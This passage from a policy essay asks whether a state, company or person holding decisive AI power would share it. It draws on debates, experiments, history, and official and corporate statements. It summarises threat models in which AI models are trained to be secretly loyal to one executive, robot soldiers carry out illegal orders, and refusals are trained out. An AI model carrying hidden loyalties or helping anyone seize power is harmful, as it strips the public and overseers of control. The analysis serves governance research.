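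The disagreement is partly about probability. Suppose that on any given day there is a 0.01% chance that the ruler asks his AI to help him become a better person. Over a century, the chance that he asks at least once is about 97%, so Herd's optimism looks reasonable. But more time helps only if he is unlikely to first ask for something that permanently closes off this path, such as an AI that never challenges him or a change to his own mind that removes his doubts. If the two kinds of request are equally likely on any given day, the chance that he asks for improvement first is only 50%, even with unlimited time. If the second kind is four times as likely, the chance is 20%.

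Another commenter pointed out that many people are already physically safe but still worry about what others think of them. A ruler with the same worry might try to control his subjects' opinions. Herd agrees that rulers would still care about status, but thinks the easiest way to be admired is to treat people well. He accepts that a ruler could instead have his AI make everyone admire him.

By the end of their debate, cousin_it and Herd found their main claims compatible. cousin_it opposes letting a small elite control AI capable of taking over the world, and Herd opposes giving everyone such an AI. Both would prefer an AI that acts on good values of its own, or no superintelligence.

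### Who reaches power

Herd's estimate depends on who would be in charge. He guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but that such people are more common among the powerful. He puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1% to 10%. If sadistic people made up 1% of the population but 10% of likely rulers, they would have to be about eleven times as likely as others to gain power. Nobody has measured this ratio for the people who might control a superintelligence.

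Some experimental evidence suggests that power affects people differently. Mead (2018) tested whether testosterone makes people more vulnerable to the corrupting effects of power. PsyPost describes an experiment in which some volunteers learned that they would be the "boss" in a group task. Those with high testosterone became more willing to say that they insist on respect and that a boss may sometimes take credit for a subordinate's ideas. The other volunteers, about 85% of the sample, did not become more narcissistic. Mead concludes that power does the most harm in the hands of those who want it most and are most likely to get it.

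Bendahan and colleagues also found that greater power increased selfishness more in leaders with high testosterone. These findings only modestly support cousin_it's side, because agreeing with a boastful statement is very different from mistreating people, and testosterone poorly predicts who will run an AI company or a government. Winning power also often requires other people's trust, as Herd says, which should exclude some of the worst candidates.

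### How far the experiments reach

Herd blames cruelty on rivalry, fear and scarcity, and the experiments remove the first two. Leaders in Bendahan's laboratory had no rivals who could replace them and no followers who could retaliate, yet many still took money from their followers against their own stated standards. People evidently don't need to feel threatened to be selfish, though taking a few francs from a classmate is much less serious than cruelty. The leaders were also students who could use the money, so the experiments do not show how they would have acted if they already had everything they wanted.

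The stakes in these experiments were small, so someone who kept $10 might still never let a stranger starve. But sharing the $10 would have been only a minor sacrifice, and nearly everyone who had earned the money and was unobserved refused to make it. When Bendahan and colleagues asked what a responsible leader would do, only 16% said he should give up 10 points so that his follower could gain 20. People therefore don't always share, even when they would lose little by it. An AI ruler could do vastly more good while giving up even less, and no experiment comes close to that ratio of benefit to sacrifice.

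The sessions were also far too short to test Herd's central prediction, that people become better over decades of security. The leaders who gained power in Bendahan's second experiment grew more selfish over 15 decisions, but they had no time to regret it, hear complaints or get bored with money. Herd's figure of 90% to 99% therefore rests on little except his judgement of human nature, and he admits that he is very uncertain.

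Dictators in these games could share their money, but they couldn't give the stranger a say in how to divide the next sum. In a 2014 experiment, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz let people either keep the right to make a decision or delegate it to someone else. Most participants valued that right beyond the money it could earn them. A ruler with the same preference might make everyone rich and still refuse to give them any say in decisions.

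## Whether the historical conditions would hold under decisive AI power

Nearly every dominant actor in the historical cases needed something from other people or had something to fear from them. An actor with decisive AI power might have neither reason to share. But a country or company would probably spend months or years ahead of its rivals before its lead became decisive, and during that time it would still depend on engineers, chip factories, voters and allies. Most of the seven conditions look very different in that period than they do afterward.

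### Workers, soldiers and officials

The need for cooperation was the strongest condition in both the American postwar order and Spain, and AI could end that need by replacing the soldiers, officials and workers on whom rulers depend. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought essay by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, estimates that if AI systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, working day and night. Robots could do physical work too. The essay cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

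The machines could end up loyal to one person without anyone having planned a dictatorship. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a country hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The engineers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

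In another scenario, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any lawful instruction. The chief executive could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and a government could eventually put some of those successors in charge of weapons.

Such a person wouldn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Afterwards he could replace even the people who had helped him. Generals and engineers who understood this would have a strong reason to refuse, but they would have to realize it while he still needed their help.

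Some people expect human work to stay valuable. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites Seb Krier's argument that people will keep a comparative advantage as long as a person and an AI together achieve slightly more than the AI alone. That advantage might preserve some wages, but it would not preserve much power, because a strike worries a ruler only if it deprives him of something he can't do without.

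Ferguson finds a comparison with horses more plausible. American farms had roughly 20 million horses in the 1910s and 1.6 million in 1974, after engines had replaced them. Unlike horses, people have the right to vote and own property, but a ruler whose machines ran the police and the courts could ignore both rights.

AI systems that replace soldiers might also be able to refuse orders, as soldiers can. Davidson and colleagues want developers to include rules against helping with coups in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's published constitution, its Claude models should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

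A ruler who controlled the training could try to train this refusal out of the models. That would be harder if other people also had to approve changes to the models, or if his existing systems refused to help train an obedient successor. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could dismantle many safeguards on his way to power, though not the ones that other institutions control. Nobody has yet shown that a model would keep refusing after a determined effort by its developers to stop it. Full automation would therefore probably end a ruler's dependence on human labour, and he would depend on the models' compliance instead only if somebody had arranged that beforehand.

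### Threats from below and abroad

Revolts and strikes would lose most of their force, but foreign threats might get worse before the lead became decisive. Ferguson compares the present American lead with the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and thinks China has rational grounds to fear it. He suggests China might act before the gap grows by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. It might not have to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to fight.

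A frightened rival gives the leader a reason to bargain. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a group whose strength won't last should demand a lasting share of power rather than promises. Countries falling behind in AI would be an extreme case, because their strength might never return. They should insist on things they could keep, such as advanced chips and their own copies of the best models, while they can still cause trouble. But the leader might respond by speeding up its AI development, since it would no longer need a bargain if it won first.

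Once the lead was decisive, the main remaining threat to the holder would be that it had misjudged its lead. Russia and China keep some of their nuclear weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. A country with far better AI would still have to find nearly all of these weapons, shoot down the missiles, or disable their launch systems, and a small error could lead to the loss of several of its cities. This is a strong reason for caution, but it may be temporary, because the holder could wait until its advantage had grown enough to remove most of the doubt.

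### Why an AI lead might not fade

A country's first nuclear weapons are extremely valuable, but once it has enough to destroy an enemy's main cities even after suffering a surprise attack, another thousand warheads hardly increase its power to deter or threaten. A much weaker rival can therefore cancel most of the leader's advantage with a small arsenal, as North Korea has done with perhaps a few dozen warheads against several thousand American ones. Anyone who expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb also had to expect the American advantage to shrink.

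A lead in AI could grow rather than fade, because AI can help design better AI. Suppose the capability of the best systems doubles every year and a rival is 12 months behind. The leader's systems are then twice as capable as the rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month and the rival stays 12 months behind, the leader's systems are 2¹², or 4,096, times as capable. A leader who foresaw this would have no reason to trade away part of its advantage before it faded.

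The example assumes that the rival can't catch up by copying. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Ferguson reports that Anthropic estimated others would match it within six to 18 months. Progress may also slow as the easier improvements run out. Even systems thousands of times as capable would not give a country decisive power while its rival could still destroy its cities.

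The people in charge might still expect their own power to end. An American president can win only two elections, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. Someone in that position might want to divide power fairly before an opponent inherited all of it, or might use the AI to stay in power. The condition of expected decline would hold for leaders who accept the limits of their office, but not for a ruler whose AI could protect his position for life.

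### Promises that nobody could break

Earlier rulers could never bind themselves completely, because they relied on people to enforce the rules. Spain's constitution survived the coup attempt of 1981 partly because officers still obeyed the king. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest in their essay for Forethought that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible. For example, a founder might agree with other parties on how to divide resources and decisions, then give control of enough weapons and computing power to an AI system that enforces the agreement and takes no further orders from him. If this worked, he could never take back what he had given up.

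The other parties would need to know that the enforcing system worked. Davidson and colleagues warn that hidden loyalties could be very hard to detect, especially if the builders were far ahead of the inspectors. Outsiders with good AI of their own could examine the system and help build it, but any who had fallen too far behind to do this would have to trust the founder's assurances.

The founder would also have to want to be bound. If he faces no threat, binding himself gains him nothing and keeps him from changing his mind later. AI could therefore make promises much easier to enforce at a time when selfish rulers no longer have a reason to make them.

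A binding agreement is more likely earlier, while several parties each think they might lose. If two countries each have a 50% chance of ending up with everything and otherwise get nothing, both should prefer a guaranteed half unless they value the second half as much as the first. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that leaders who don't know who would benefit from a coup have good reason to support protections against one. But nobody could correct an unbreakable agreement that turned out to be unjust.

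### Leaving safely, and sharing what belongs to others

An AI enforcer could also make leaving power safer than any amnesty could, by protecting a former ruler's life and property for as long as the system ran. But a ruler with decisive power would already be safe, so this guarantee would remove one objection to sharing power without giving him a reason to share it. It would be most useful to someone who had broken the law to gain power, and the public might be least willing to grant it to him.

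Redistributing other people's property would be easiest while the leader was still gaining power. A government could seize AI companies and distribute the shares to its citizens, much as Taiwan's government sold landlords' fields to their tenants, and this might make its rule more popular. Once one actor owned everything, there would be no one else's property left to redistribute.

A holder of decisive AI power might still have resources that nobody was using. If it gave away galaxies it had never reached, it would lose only a claim to them. But if it kept control of the weapons, the new owners would hold their galaxies only as long as it let them.

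### What it costs to give away half

People who expect a ruler with decisive AI power to be generous often cite abundance as their main reason. How well the argument works depends on what the ruler wants.

Suppose the holder of decisive AI power owns 1,000 units of resources and wants only comfort, in the broadest sense. One unit gives him 50 points of satisfaction out of a possible 100, nine units give him 90 and 99 units give him 99, following the formula 100x / (x + 1) for x units. All 1,000 units give him 99.9 points and 500 give him 99.8, so he would barely notice losing half.

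A second ruler values every unit of resources equally. For example, he might want as many happy copies of himself as possible, or as many shrines to himself. If he gave away half of his resources, he would get only half as much of what he wants.

Most people probably want some things of each kind. A third ruler wants comfort as much as the first does, but also gets one point from every unit he spends on shrines. He spends nine units on comfort and the rest on shrines, because a tenth unit of comfort would add less than a point.

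| What the ruler wants | Points from 1,000 units | Points from 500 units | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort only | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.1% |
| Every unit equally | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Comfort, then shrines | 90 + 991 = 1,081 | 90 + 491 = 581 | 46% |

If the third ruler owned only 10 units, he would get 91 points from them and about 83 from half of them, a loss of just over 8%. When he is a hundred times richer, he loses much more by sharing half, because comfort no longer accounts for most of what he values. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue more generally that very rich people will spend most of their resources on whatever they never get enough of, whether that is other people's welfare or shrines.

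The record of giving by very rich people is not especially encouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. They call this weak evidence, and some billionaires plan to give more later.

Doubt about the lead affects these rulers differently. Suppose each is 95% sure that his lead is decisive and would lose everything if he tried to keep it all and was wrong. For the ruler who wants only comfort, trying to keep everything is then worth 0.95 × 99.9, or about 95 points, while sharing half is worth 99.8. He would try to keep everything only if he were more than 99.9% sure. For the ruler who values every unit equally, trying to keep everything is worth 950 points and sharing half is worth 500. He would share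 half only if he thought his lead more likely to fail than to hold.

### Whether the gains from pluralism would persuade a ruler

Moral trade helps people who have to live with others whose values differ from theirs, but it does less for someone who already owns everything. Suppose a ruler shared half of what he owned and could then trade so well that the future turned out 80% as good, by his own standards, as one he designed alone. Sharing without trade would get him only 50%, but keeping everything would get him 100%.

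Pluralism becomes attractive to a holder of decisive AI power if he wants to do what is right but doubts that he knows what that is. Suppose he thinks his present values have a 30% chance of being correct, and that a future designed around the wrong values would be nearly worthless. Ruling alone then achieves 30% of the possible value on average. If he shares power widely, there might be a 90% chance that someone holds the correct view and can bargain for half of the possible value, for an average of 45%.

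The ruler might reply that he could keep power and ask his AI to improve his values first. If he expected this to raise his chance of being right above 45%, he would see no need to share power. He should probably be less confident than that, because reflection can make people's values diverge further. But the argument would persuade only a ruler who cares about being right. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would dismiss the idea of letting long reflection decide their values, or would dislike the person they might become.

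A ruler with decisive power could still give up advantage out of conviction, though the experiments on giving suggest that only some rulers would. Concern for reputation is a less reliable motive, because the ruler could control what people heard about him.

### The seven conditions before and after

| Condition | While the lead is not yet decisive | Once it is decisive | What might preserve it |
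|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Strong, and perhaps growing | Almost gone | Doubt about the lead; rivals' nuclear weapons |
| Expected decline | Strong if rivals can copy | Gone for a permanent ruler | Term limits and other limits on office |
| Need for cooperation | Strong but shrinking | Gone once machines do the essential work | AI systems that refuse to serve one person |
| Means of binding | Partial | Potentially stronger than ever, but a selfish ruler has no reason to use them | An agreement made earlier |
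| Safe exit | Uncertain | Available if the ruler wants it | AI enforcement of his guarantees |
| Cost borne by others | Common | Rare | Resources that nobody uses yet |
| Reputation or conviction | Mixed with self-interest | Reputation weak; conviction intact | The ruler's character and how he gained power |

AI would most weaken the conditions that best explain why dominant powers shared their advantages in the past. Those conditions would still hold while the lead was incomplete, so that would be the best time for other people to obtain a share.

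### A state, a company or one person

A state with decisive power over the rest of the world could still share power at home. If the United States gained such a lead and its elections and courts kept working, about 340 million people would have some say in how it used its power. This would be far more pluralistic than rule by one person, but Americans make up only about 4% of humanity, and foreigners would depend on what American voters thought foreigners deserved.

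A company cannot decide alone whether to keep or share its lead in AI while its government can restrict its models. In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). A company could decide alone only if its AI became powerful enough for it to defy the state, and by then the AI might also have replaced most of the employees who could object.

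Of the possible holders, a single person would face the fewest limits. Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, leaders of AI projects and military officials, all of whom start with authority over an institution. So a state or company could come under one person's control while keeping its name and legal form. Others in the institution would have some leverage as long as that person needed them to run it. After that, almost everything would depend on the person's character and on what the AI systems would refuse to do.

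### What American officials have said

The American government has offered to share AI products with its allies while keeping its lead. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) presents exports as a way to strengthen ties with allies, spread American standards and "maintain technological dominance". Ferguson quotes a March 2026 legislative framework in which the administration described its national strategy as achieving "global AI dominance". Trump's executive order of June 2026 repeats the phrase (Federal Register, 2026).

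In September 2026 Trump said that the winner of the AI race would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world (Innocent, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, 2026). He told the United Nations that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). At the Security Council the next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed new global governance but said that the United States wanted its allies and partners "to share in the benefits" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). In October Trump set out plans for a Superintelligence Force under the director of national intelligence. *Trump Expands On Plans For New Superintelligence Force* (International Business Times, 2026) describes the force's job as maintaining American dominance.

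The United States has also negotiated with China, mostly about safety. Huizhong Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that in September the two governments agreed on a way to communicate about AI incidents. In November, just after Washington tightened its limits on chip exports, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Both countries can want fewer accidents without wanting to give up their positions.

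In the September debate, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Openness suits a country that is behind, so his speech is weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

### What the companies have said

AI companies have spoken more directly about sharing power. In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that centralising AI "in one company or country could lead to ruin", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. That April, OpenAI promised in *Our principles* to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" and said it wanted to put truly general AI in as many people's hands as possible.

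The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman did not mention competing providers. OpenAI could therefore remain a central supplier and still describe the result as decentralised. Its customers could use the technology but would not control it, and OpenAI could cut them off.

In July Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would set standards and give AI technology to countries and companies that followed its rules. The forum would resemble the institutions the United States built after 1945. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, because outsiders can see little of what a company does inside its data centres.

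Anthropic wants both to limit the concentration of AI power and to extend the American lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined Altman at the Security Council in asking the world to make sure that no single company or country ended up with all the power of AI. Four months earlier, as Ferguson reports, Anthropic had urged American policymakers to "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". It argued that tighter restrictions could leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

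The two positions are compatible if the United States and its allies hold the lead together and later share its benefits. But if AI began to speed up its own development, a lead of that length could become decisive whether or not Anthropic intended it to.

### What legally binds them

In its charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, but the public can't sue the company to enforce either commitment.

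OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares.

The companies have some further checks. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated safety conditions. Anthropic set up a trust that can elect a majority of its board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. These arrangements give a few more people the power to object, but they don't oblige either company to share a decisive lead.

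American law gives the government considerable power over AI companies, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed, but requires them to share little. Under the June executive order, they can voluntarily submit powerful new models for government review up to 30 days before release. The president must obey the Constitution, answer to the courts and leave office when his term ends. Those limits protect Americans far more than anyone else, and no treaty requires the United States to share an AI lead with other countries.

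Davidson and colleagues propose rules that would divide power inside a state. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person could command enough of it to stage a coup. AI companies would give several independent institutions access to their most advanced capabilities. Presidents and chief executives who accepted such rules now would give up power that they don't yet have and might never get, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving it up once they have it.
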